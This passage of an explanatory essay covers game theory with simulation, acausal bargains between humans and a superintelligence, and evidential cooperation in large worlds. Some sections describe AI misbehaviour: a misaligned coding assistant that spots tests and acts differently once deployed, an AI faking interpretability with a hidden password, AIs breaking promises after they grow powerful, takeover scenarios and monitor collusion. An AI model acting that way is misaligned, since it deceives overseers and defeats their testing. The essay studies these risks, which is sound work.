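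Outside this class, the benefits can go to either player or to neither. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. An example is a game in which the simulator wins a dollar by guessing the other's number and loses a dollar by missing. The reverse can happen too, as in this game, where the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
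|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player picks Left, which is better for it whichever row the simulator picks. The simulator therefore picks Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the column player expects to be simulated, it picks Right because the simulator will then reply with Up, which gives the simulator 1 and the column player 2. Simulating lowers the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1, even though it is free and optional.

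Being able to simulate can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a successful business worth 100 to each. One of them would then protect their share of the profits with a four-letter password. Guessing the password isn't worth the risk, since there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail. But a partner who could cheaply simulate the choice of password would steal the money, so the person choosing the password refuses to start the business.

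All these results assume that the simulator gives its best reply to whatever it learns, so it can't follow a policy of refusing unfair demands, which was the predictor's main defence in the ten-dollar game. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the results.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that one version of this question, whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one, is co-NP-hard for games in general. Nobody knows how to solve such problems in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size). Typical games are much easier. If the payoffs are drawn at random and simulation is cheap, each player uses at most two options in any equilibrium, and all the equilibria can be found in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

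### A simulated player with its own dice

Alice's programmer learns exactly what the assistant will do. But if the assistant decides by rolling dice that nobody can predict, a simulation reveals only the probability of each action, however much computing time it uses.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that such randomisation removes the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game. Bob submits a robot to act for him, and Alice can simulate it at a cost of 2. Each player gets 20 from mutual trust, but if Alice is betrayed, she loses 100 and Bob gets 100.

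1. Trusting a robot that cooperates with probability q earns Alice 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100. This is positive when q is above 5/6.
2. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she can't get her money back, so she will trust any robot above that threshold. Bob therefore submits one that only just passes. It earns him about 33 when Alice trusts it, compared with 20 for a fully honest robot.
3. Trusting this robot earns Alice almost nothing, which doesn't cover the cost of 2. She stops simulating.
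4. Without simulation, Bob's best robot always betrays, so Alice walks out.

The result extends to games in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own. The simulated player can adjust its behaviour until the simulator gains nothing by simulating it.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially, in a way his robot can't detect. Suppose that partial trust pays each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and pays Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it betrays. Alice then prefers full trust to partial trust only if 120q − 100 is greater than 35q − 25, so the robot's probability of cooperating, q, must be above about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he usually submits a robot that cooperates with about that probability, and Alice profits from it. In equilibrium, 8% of the time he instead submits a robot that always betrays. Alice simulates about 31% of the time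 and otherwise trusts partially. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues find that simulation can also help when the players must both trust each other and coordinate. In games like the password game, being able to randomize is an advantage, because a randomly generated password stays secret even from a partner who can read the program that generated it.

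### A player that can tell it is being simulated

The assumption that the simulated player can't react is harder to defend for capable agents. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in an example about a company testing a coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code in them, and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to write insecure code once released.

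If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so after a clean record the chance that the assistant is misaligned would be lower than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises the tests can behave well in all of them and badly afterwards. The company then learns nothing from a clean record, and the chance of misalignment is still 50%.

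To extend the example, suppose that the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks and doesn't remember earlier ones. It has to use the same rate of insecure code, r, throughout. It passes every test with probability (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the average number of insecure programs it gets to write after release is

10,000 × r × (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰

The assistant does best by setting r at about 0.1%, which gives an average of 3.7. An assistant that recognised the tests could write all 10,000. Most of the protection therefore comes from the assistant not knowing whether it is being tested.

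*Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a 2024 economic model with a similar result. Given enough tests that an AI can neither recognise nor remember, the tester can do as well as if it knew which AIs were misaligned. Some misaligned AIs eventually slip up, and the rest behave well to avoid detection, as Bobble does.

Forgetting makes the simulated player's problem harder. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include simulated tests among their benchmark problems for forgetful agents. They note that finding the best strategy in such problems is NP-hard in general, and instead look for strategies that no small adjustment would improve.

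### Which player is in doubt?

In the trust game, Bobble is the player being predicted and also the one tempted to cheat. Alice can simulate Bobble to check whether it will cooperate, and once she knows that it will, trusting it is also her most profitable reply. Bobble therefore has no reason to worry about what she will do with the information. Being predictable makes Bobble trustworthy, and it gains 25 as a result.

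Dai's simulated prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual defection because the weaker player doubts the stronger player, who does the predicting. The weaker player's own predictability doesn't remove that doubt.

Kovařík and colleagues' model gives the same result for the prisoner's dilemma. The simulator does best by defecting whatever it learns, so it would never pay for a simulation. Both players defect, as they would without the option to simulate. The prisoner's dilemma isn't a generalised trust game, because even a binding promise to cooperate would earn the simulated player a payoff of only 0.

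Alice's game shows that the difference lies in which player can predict the other. Suppose that Bobble could simulate Alice, but she couldn't simulate Bobble. If Bobble learned that she would trust it, it would betray her for 150 instead of cooperating for 25. If it learned that she would walk out, its choice wouldn't matter. Simulating Alice would never change what Bobble does, so she would walk out. The payoffs are unchanged, but the deal is lost because the player who can predict is now the one tempted to cheat.

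An acausal exchange like the one between T and S usually involves both doubts. If T has much more computing time than S, it can settle its doubt about S by running S's program, but S's doubt about T remains.

### Simulation in both directions

When each player can examine the other, cooperation is possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that simulate each other before acting. If the programs share a source of random numbers, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Without a shared source, the range is narrower, and also narrower than what programs can achieve by comparing each other's code.

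Partial information about the other program can also support cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program only probabilities about which program it is facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more informative probabilities increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a possible danger, because mutual cooperation in their setting represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

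In a third arrangement, a device simulates both players and shows them the result. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, find that a single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have watched the simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect.

Their remedy is to give the players in each simulation a simulation device of their own. Each time a device is about to start a simulation, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it doesn't, so the chain eventually ends. Players at every level see the simulations below them before they choose, but they can't tell whether they themselves are real. Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs.

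Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation below them. With a refusal rate of p, a player at any level has a probability p of being real. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the players above see the defection and defect too, so the real players get 1 each. Defecting therefore yields 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, on average, while cooperating yields 3. Cooperation is stable if p is below one half. If p is 1%, defecting yields an average of 1.04.

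Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round. It therefore also has the drawbacks of repeated games. For example, a player could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below the current level is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect every time if the partner objects.

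The device would spare a weaker player the work of analysing a stronger one. But at a refusal rate of 1%, a chain contains 99 simulations on average, so the device would have to run the stronger player's program about that many times for each real decision. The weaker player would also have to trust whoever had the computing power to build it.

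## Bargains between humans and a superintelligence

Humans would be the weaker player in any bargain with a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at practically everything. It could predict them in detail, but they could not predict it. Some people have still hoped that such an AI would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies even if nobody managed to make it care about human welfare. They reason that agents who follow functional or updateless decision theory cooperate with each other. In 2022 Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued that this hope rests on a misunderstanding of the theory.

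### The monkeys and the paperclip maximiser

In Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, an entity called Omicron fills both boxes regardless of what the participant will do. An agent that follows functional decision theory then takes both. It takes one box in the original problem only because the predictor leaves that box empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the same agent defects, because the rock's move is the same whatever the agent does.

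In Soares's main example, humans are monkeys who build a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If they build it by accident, or because they can't stop themselves, then to the AI they are like the rock, and it gains nothing by sparing them. It already exists, and it gets more paperclips by turning the monkeys into paperclips.

Now suppose the monkeys have locked the AI in a box, it can't manipulate them, and they alone decide whether to release it, all of which Soares finds very unrealistic. The monkeys offer to release it in return for half of the reachable universe. The AI would have to hand over that half long after its release, when it is far more intelligent. It could then consider whether the monkeys would have kept it locked up if it was going to cheat.

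Perhaps the humans looked over the AI's code, understood some of it, and saw a 50% chance that it would keep its promise to give them half the universe. They then released it because that chance seemed better than anything the next AI would offer. Since they would also have released an AI that planned to cheat but looked the same to them, the AI loses nothing by cheating and ends up with twice as many paperclips as it would by keeping its promise.

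A short calculation, constructed here for illustration, shows what the AI would need in order to pay. Let a be the probability that people release an AI that will pay, and b the probability that they release one that won't. If the price is a fraction x of everything the AI gains from its freedom, paying is worth (1 − x)a on average and cheating is worth b. The AI does better by paying only if

x < (a − b)/a

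If people release 60% of the AIs that would keep the bargain and 20% of those that would cheat, the AI would hand over up to two thirds of its gains. If they release 60% and 55%, it would hand over up to about 8%. If they can't tell the two kinds apart, it would hand over nothing, however small the request.

Soares doesn't think people could gain anything by being slightly better than chance at spotting cheats, because the relevant probabilities concern one particular AI. People may well approve of good AIs more often than bad ones across all the AIs they might build, but the AI will ask whether their decision about its own code depended on what it would later do. A superintelligence could study its makers closely and find that they never looked in the right place, in which case a and b would be practically equal for it. Only an AI that had to settle its policy before it could study its makers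 would rely on the averages across possible AIs.

An AI that needs human trust has a reason to be easy to understand, but a stronger reason to only seem so. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password, "potato", in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with partners who can find it. An alien superintelligence would find the password and get cooperation, while humans would miss it, release the AI and get nothing. This would let the AI cheat humans and still keep its valuable trading partners.

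People who could read the AI would still need to know what share it was really offering. If another developer was close behind, the next AI might underbid them, and the paperclip maximiser could make its deal with that AI instead. They would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half in terms of the AI's own concepts. Soares concludes that anyone able to check all this could more easily build an AI that did good things without a bargain. That seems right for a deal over half the universe, but it is less obvious for a modest request, since checking that an AI will leave one planet alone may be easier than giving it human values. Even so, people would have to predict how the AI would behave after it had changed enormously.

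### Promises made by a younger AI

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes an AI still young enough for people to shut down. A reckless developer is two months from completing another AI, which would kill everyone and destroy the first AI. Humans and the first AI would both gain if humans let it grow into a superintelligence and it then gave them a large share of the universe.

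Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to keep such a promise out of honour. On their account, people often keep promises that no longer benefit them, because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when reputation matters. They doubt that AI training would produce the same dislike. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody could punish a superintelligence.

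Even if the young AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake about what it would do later. It might mean its promise when it was weaker but no longer feel bound by it after becoming more powerful, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement compares the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. For a buyer who can't tell which is which, the purchase makes sense only if the chance of getting a working car is above 80%. But a clever salesman can change those odds by showing working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. The buyer therefore can't rely on how honest salesmen are on average.

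The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but humans would have no way to tell whether the tools worked. Two superintelligences might read each other and cooperate, like the programs that cooperate when they can prove their opponent will. Humans couldn't take part, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would not give them even a little in return.

### Could people learn to read an AI?

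One reply to Soares is that humans may get better at understanding how AIs work. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, hopes this will come from research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to get an AI to report what it actually knows. If people could tell whether an AI meant to cheat, their decision to release it would depend on its intentions, as Soares requires. Noosphere89 also expects AI to improve slowly enough for people to keep up, and estimates only a 2–3% chance that the first human-level AI rapidly improves itself beyond human understanding.

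This would make people less likely to release an AI that would break its bargains, so it addresses the right part of the problem. But an AI's intentions may change as it becomes much more intelligent, so a young AI could truthfully report that it intends to keep its side of a bargain and still be wrong about what it will do. The reply therefore works better for bargains that the AI must fulfill soon, before it has changed much.

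Noosphere89 also argues that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many humans and infinitely many unaligned AIs (AIs that don't share human aims), so the two sides would have equal bargaining power and get half each. A commenter objected that infinite groups can't be compared in this way and need some system of weights. The objection seems correct. Whole numbers and multiples of ten are both infinite in number, but only about a tenth of the numbers in any long run of whole numbers are multiples of ten.

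### Rewards for AIs in simulations

It would matter less that people on Earth can't read an AI if someone else could check its behaviour and pay for it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to an online forum in 2007. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, took a related approach and wrote directly to AIs, giving them practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. Matolcsi's own proposal runs as follows:

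1. In some worlds, people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their aims, and they spread through a large part of the universe.
2. They spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI that has only just taken over can't tell it is in one.
3. In some simulations an unaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it must spare the people, prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, and alter its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes capable enough to find out where it is.
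4. An AI that complies gets ten planets in the real universe. One that doesn't gets, at best, a server to run on.
5. In the worlds where people fail, a real AI takes over. It can't rule out being in a simulation, so it spares Earth. This costs it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it isn't.

The AI can then conquer the rest of the universe. It will eventually become confident that it is real, but by then it will already have changed its code. As in policy selection, the AI chooses its policy while still uncertain. The people who reward it have superintelligent help and can watch what it does, so the reward depends on its behaviour in the way Soares requires.

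If s is the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, sparing Earth is worthwhile when 10s > 1 − s, which means s is above about 9%. Suppose that people succeed in half of all worlds and that each successful civilisation simulates nine takeovers. Nine out of ten AIs in this position would then be simulated.

Matolcsi deliberately asks little of the AI. He would give it the full ten planets for leaving people alone, fewer in proportion to how many it killed while taking over, and two if only some population survived. He would give up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He thinks this avoids the problem of specifying human values, because the AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it learned in training to predict what people would approve of.

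Matolcsi also insists that the proposal isn't a threat, because AIs that refuse should still end up glad to exist. Soares had rejected plans to punish copies of an AI, arguing that a functional agent would refuse to give in because giving in attracts more threats.

### The price of sparing Earth

The AI's greatest loss may be time. The quickest way to start spreading through space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi estimates that the yearly loss could be as high as one part in 100 million if aliens are also expanding. He thinks enough people would care about saving their families to set aside one part in ten million to compensate the AI.

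Whether that is enough depends on how often people succeed. Let h be the share of worlds in which they do, c the fraction of its universe an AI gives up by sparing Earth, and g the fraction of theirs that successful people pay. Assume that all these worlds have equal resources and that the AI values each extra galaxy as much as the last. A policy of sparing Earth then benefits the AI when h × g is greater than (1 − h) × c, or

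g > c(1 − h)/h

For a year's delay at one part in 100 million, this gives:

| Share of worlds where people succeed | Fraction they must pay to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | about 1 in 11 million |
| 1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | ten times everything they have |

Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million would be enough for success rates of about 9% or higher. He accepts that with success rates as low as one in a billion, people would hardly have enough resources to compensate an AI for a year's delay.

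The number of simulations doesn't appear in this calculation. To an AI that cares only about how many planets it gets, one simulation in which it gets ten million is worth as much as a million simulations in which it gets ten each. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, therefore called the mass simulation a distraction from the underlying trade, and Soares made a similar criticism. Matolcsi accepted the point for ideal reasoners but kept the simulations, because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner and might simply estimate how likely it is to be in a simulation.

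Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that wins could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it can safely pursue its own goals. If Alice and Bob could fight over a pie and Bob has only a small chance of winning, Bob might expect a similarly small share from a peaceful settlement. Bushnaq doubted that simulations would improve on this, and saw no reason why humanity's share should be enough for a billion years of survival rather than one.

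Matolcsi replied that the payments would take far more resources than the simulations. An AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain another, whereas many people would gladly give up ten to save Earth. This answers the worry about competing simulations well. People's chance of success still sets a limit, but Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought one part in 100 million of the expected resources would probably be enough to save people's lives.

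### Who is really paying?

Soares came to agree that the proposal amounts to a trade offered by people who succeed, but he doubted that they would have enough to offer. He distinguished between being unsure of an outcome and the outcome varying from world to world. Someone may put humanity's chances at 50% only because they don't know how hard the task is. If it is too hard for present-day humanity, nearly every version of present-day humanity will fail, and hardly anyone will be left to provide what was offered.

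Soares quantifies this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. Suppose success would take 75 lucky events, each with even odds. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 40 billion trillion, would succeed. He estimates that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for people in the other branches, even if they spent everything they had.

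Success is more common among branches that separated earlier, because different people were born in them. But survivors in those branches would have many more failed civilisations to rescue and less reason to care about any particular one.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that a few chance events can determine whether an important researcher is born or falls ill. They argued that if 75 such events made almost no difference, then Soares's work on AI safety could make almost no difference either. Soares replied that it is still worth working when you don't know which kind of world you are in. He agreed that 75 events starting 50 years ago could very likely change the outcome, but his best guess was that saving a doomed Earth now would take more.

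Several commenters preferred to think of the arrangement as insurance, in which each civilisation resolves, before it knows how competent it is, to rescue others if it succeeds. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life, including aliens, controls about half of all resources, and thought that preventing the worst killing would take fairly few resources even if the true share were a thousandth. Soares expected the insurance to require large commitments because civilisations tend to fail for the same reasons. He also thought people on Earth would deserve little credit for such a rescue, comparing them to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says that they would do the same if they were big and strong.

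Wei Dai questioned whether people would keep their side of the bargain once the danger had passed, since nothing they do today can bind them then. He compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all their adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult would probably honour such a vow if it covered only one part in 100 million of their money. Dai replied that even this might seem a lot to future people who could use every extra resource for something they valued. Matolcsi later settled for promising to support the plan if no serious new objection came up.

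This is the problem of the young AI's promise with the roles reversed. Humans would be asked to keep their side of the bargain after they were already safe and had nothing to gain by it. But the AI doesn't need to be certain that they will. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, they only have to offer twice as much as they would if it were certain.

### Whether the AI can tell where it is

In 2022 Soares argued that an AI would recognise the real world because it would find far more computing power there than in any simulation, along with a convincing explanation of its own origins. It could test its surroundings by factoring very large numbers or by watching the stock market react to its trades.

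These tests would expose simulations run on today's computers. People who controlled galaxies could run much better ones, and Matolcsi suggests they could even let life evolve on real planets and watch from a distance. His conditions also require the AI to commit before it runs any tests.

Soares then objected that simulators can easily invent a plausible civilisation but may not know which civilisations physics produces. He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but extremely hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Simulators might therefore use nearly all their resources on AIs that exist nowhere else, and have almost nothing to offer the real ones.

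Matolcsi and Soares began drafting a bet for a panel of judges to settle, but before they had finished, Soares conceded that this objection was wrong. The simulated AIs would themselves exist in the physical world, and a real AI should accept the trade if it couldn't tell its own situation from theirs. The simulators could also avoid guesswork by finding a real alien civilisation in their territory and hiding until it built an unaligned AI. Another commenter, dxu, was still not persuaded and thought an ideal reasoner could conclude that it wasn't simulated.

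Soares's concession was limited. He argued that if the aliens are real, the simulators have no need to hide and could approach the AI to buy the people who built it. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to store copies of human minds. Some buyers might be kind, but others might want the copies for their own purposes, so he expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant. He still thought it fair to say that the AI would kill everyone. Matolcsi wants people to go on living on Earth, and stored copies would not achieve that unless the buyers insisted on it.

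### The least the weaker side must offer

Soares often discusses an AI that gives up half the universe, but preserving Earth would require far less. Greenblatt thought Soares's arguments worked against an AI giving up a large share but not a tiny one. A star system is roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the reachable universe. By the earlier formula, an AI would give up that much if its release had depended on its later conduct by even one part in 10²⁴.

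Soares accepts the figure but thinks a superintelligence could rule out even a dependence that small. It would need about as much evidence as it takes to believe that a fair coin will not land heads 80 times in a row. He thinks it could get that evidence by studying how people had examined it, since their mistakes would leave traces.

It is unclear whether any reasoner could justifiably be so confident. But a slight doubt wouldn't be enough to save Earth, because it would also have to give the AI more reason to spare people than to use the same resources in other ways. As Soares points out, an AI that worries about hidden simulators has no obvious reason to think that they want living humans rather than giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants are the most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and that they would care about its inhabitants. His answer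 is plausible, but it relies on a guess about who runs simulations.

Humans also might not survive even if an AI would accept little in return for sparing Earth. Matolcsi conceded that an AI racing to take over might kill huge numbers of people because winning would be worth far more to it than the planets it would forfeit. Habryka added that survivors might build a rival AI if the first one held back. But Greenblatt thought an AI might spare people because it was slightly kind, in which case they wouldn't need a trade.

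The calculations suggest that the weaker party can offer something worthwhile even when the two are far apart in power. If people succeed as often as they fail, those who succeed need to give the AI only slightly more than it gives up by sparing Earth, and that can be a minute fraction of what it owns. The AI has reason to accept if the offer, discounted by the chance that the other party exists and keeps its word, is worth more than what the AI gives up.

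But after a takeover, people on Earth couldn't offer the AI even this small amount. In Matolcsi's proposal, the AI's trading partners control galaxies and have superintelligent advisers, so they are roughly its equals. The people on Earth benefit from the trade without giving anything in return or checking that the AI complies. The claim that trade requires parties somewhat close in power seems partly right. The beneficiaries can be helpless, but somebody must be able to offer the AI more than it gives up and, in this proposal, to observe what it does.

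### Refusing to produce

People on Earth would have more leverage if a superintelligence wanted something they had not yet made. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that can take whatever people own and has no long-term stake in their future. It wants zinc, and people can produce either a large surplus or just enough for themselves. The AI would steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need unless it pays in advance.

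Suppose that buying a delivery of zinc is worth 10 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 8. The zinc arrives after the AI pays, so the AI values the purchase at 10β, where β measures its patience on a scale from 0 to 1. It pays in advance if β is at least 0.8. The people then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

This is ordinary causal trade, because the AI's payment leads people to produce zinc. They don't need to read its mind because they are paid first. But the model assumes that buying from people is worth more to the AI than ignoring them. Thompson argues that even a much more capable AI might leave routine work to humans to concentrate on harder problems. That advantage would disappear if the AI could build machines that did the work more cheaply. In the model, the AI can also only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, which leaves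 out an AI that would rather clear them away and use their land and materials itself. Refusing to produce zinc would achieve nothing against such an AI.

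## Cooperation by correlation between agents with unequal resources

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017, extends the twins' reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma to distant strangers. A large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do, want different things and are too far away to affect us. An agent that decides to give some weight to their values gains evidence that they are doing the same for its values. Unlike most of the proposed bargains with a superintelligence, ECL doesn't require anyone to predict or check what another agent will do. The agent needs a rough idea of what the others value, but it doesn't have to simulate any of them.

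*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which each party acts only if the other does, and often tries to simulate the other. Johannes Treutlein, who built a formal model of ECL in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled distinction between the two. Working out what a similar agent would do, given one's own choice, raises much the same questions as simulating it. ECL does count as acausal trade if the term is broadened to include cooperation through correlation.

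### Finding the corresponding choice

Twins have the same options, so each choice by one twin corresponds to the same choice by the other. Unequal agents have different options, so they can't match their choices this way. Suppose that one agent can pay $1 to give another $10, and the other can transfer any sum in return. The first agent's payment could correspond to a transfer of $2 or of $9. The two may not even agree on what counts as doing nothing. If the first agent could also give $1 at no cost to itself, the second might see that as the least it should expect, while the first saw it as a favour.

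Lukas Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, proposes that the corresponding choice is the decision to follow a certain abstract procedure. An agent following it looks for a joint plan that assigns an action to every participant and meets these conditions:

1. The agent expects its own values to do better if it follows the plan than if it simply pursues its own goals, because following the plan makes the others more likely to follow it too.
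2. Every other participant expects the same, by its own estimate of how much its choice reveals about the others' choices.
3. Separate agents could plausibly settle on this plan. For example, it shares the gains fairly, and no other plan would be better for everyone.

A rich agent and a poor one can both decide to follow the procedure, although it will lead them to act differently. Both also have the same reason to follow it, since it calls for a sacrifice only from an agent that expects to gain by it. Finnveden therefore thinks these two decisions could be closely correlated even when the resulting actions have little in common.

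### A large gift for a small one

In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Both expect to gain from any transfer between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

In a hypothetical example with a wider gap, each agent can give up 1 unit to benefit the other. The stronger agent gains 2 units if the weaker does this, and the weaker gains 10 if the stronger does. Each thinks its own cooperation raises the other's probability of cooperating by 0.3. If both give in full, the weaker agent expects to gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for the 1 it gives up, but the stronger expects only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it won't take part.

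But the stronger agent can give less. If it gives a fraction k of its full gift, it loses k and the weaker agent receives 10k. The stronger agent gains if k is below 0.6, and the weaker agent gains if k is above 1/3.

| Share of the full gift that the stronger agent gives | Weaker agent's expected gain | Stronger agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
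| 33.3% | 0 | 0.27 |

At 60%, the weaker agent expects 1.8 in return for its 1, while the stronger agent breaks even. Any share between a third and 60% benefits both agents.

Finnveden derives a general test for whether such a range exists. Call the benefit an agent can provide per unit of cost its *leverage*, and the amount by which its cooperation raises the chance of the other's its *influence*. If at least one side can scale its gift up or down, a deal exists when

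influence × influence × leverage × leverage > 1

with one factor of each kind for each agent. Here the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 × 10, or 1.8. Two weak agents with the same influence would get 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 × 2, or 0.36, and couldn't trade. The weak agent can therefore make a deal with the strong one but not with another like itself. What helps is the strong agent's leverage, not its wealth. An agent with a hundred times the resources that could still provide only 2 for each 1 it spent would be no better a partner.

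### Many agents on each side

Finnveden's next example has two agents with little influence on each other. One wants paperclips, and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. The other wants staples, and can make either for $6. If each has an influence of 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1, or 0.06, so they can't trade.

The result changes if the universe contains vast numbers of both kinds. Suppose there are a million of each, and every agent has an influence of 0.2 on others of its own kind and 0.1 on the other kind. A paperclip-lover who cooperates can expect about 200,000 more paperclip-lovers and 100,000 more staple-lovers to cooperate. Each paperclip-lover gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each staple-lover gives up k staples to make k paperclips. The paperclip-lovers therefore give up 200,000 paperclips and receive 100,000k, so they gain if k is above 2. By the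 same calculation, the staple-lovers give up 200,000k staples and receive 600,000, so they gain if k is below 3. Both kinds gain if k is between 2 and 3.

In groups this large, an agent's own sacrifice is negligible. The range depends on how the agent's influence on the other kind compares with its influence on its own kind, so halving every influence would leave the range unchanged. The relative size of the groups affects the terms but not whether a deal exists. If there were ten times as many staple-lovers, each would have to make only 0.2 to 0.3 paperclips. This assumes that both sides agree on the numbers, but Finnveden notes that they might not, because each agent could treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common.

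### Setting the terms without a negotiation

Finnveden's procedure requires a fair plan but doesn't define fairness. Treutlein treats the choice of plan as a bargaining problem, although nobody in ECL bargains. Agents who can't communicate need terms that each would think of independently, and Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution. Under that solution, the stronger agent in the constructed example would give about 47% of its full gift and gain 0.13, while the weaker would gain 0.40. Giving 40% would make the gains equal, but that percentage depends on the units used to measure each agent's values, while the Nash percentage doesn't.

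Another approach is to put everyone's values on a common scale and maximise the total. Treutlein shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without harming somebody else. But a scaling rule that ignores what each would get without a deal may leave some worse off than if they had stayed out.

The poorer agent doesn't always make the smaller sacrifice. In one of Treutlein's examples, a richer agent has 10 units of a resource and a poorer one has 5. Each unit either agent spends on the richer agent's goals is worth 1 to the richer agent. The poorer agent's goals have diminishing returns, and x units spent on them by either agent are worth √(2x) to the poorer agent. If each agent spends only on its own goals, the richer gets 10 and the poorer about 3.16.

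Because of the diminishing returns, both agents spend the same amount on the poorer agent's goals in an efficient deal. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on them, which gives the richer agent 11.3 and the poorer 3.84. The poorer agent gives 3.15 of its 5 units to the richer agent's goals, while the richer gives only 1.85 of its 10 to the poorer agent's. Both still gain, because the first units the richer agent spends on the poorer one's goals achieve far more than the last units the poorer would have spent on them itself.

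An agent's gains from cooperation also depend on how common it expects the other kind to be. In a model with two equally rich kinds of agent and square-root returns, each kind gains about 41% from the best deal if it expects half of all agents to be of the other kind. If each expects only a quarter, the gain falls to about 5%. Treutlein follows Stuart Armstrong in calling this a "double decrease", because each agent gives less to the other kind and also puts less weight on what it gets back. The gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

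The Nash solution also depends on what happens if there is no deal, which is unclear. The natural assumption is that each agent would pursue its own goals. Alternatively, each agent could choose a threat that improves its bargaining position, which could favour an agent with more power to do harm. Treutlein shows that such threats can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### Leaving the weak out

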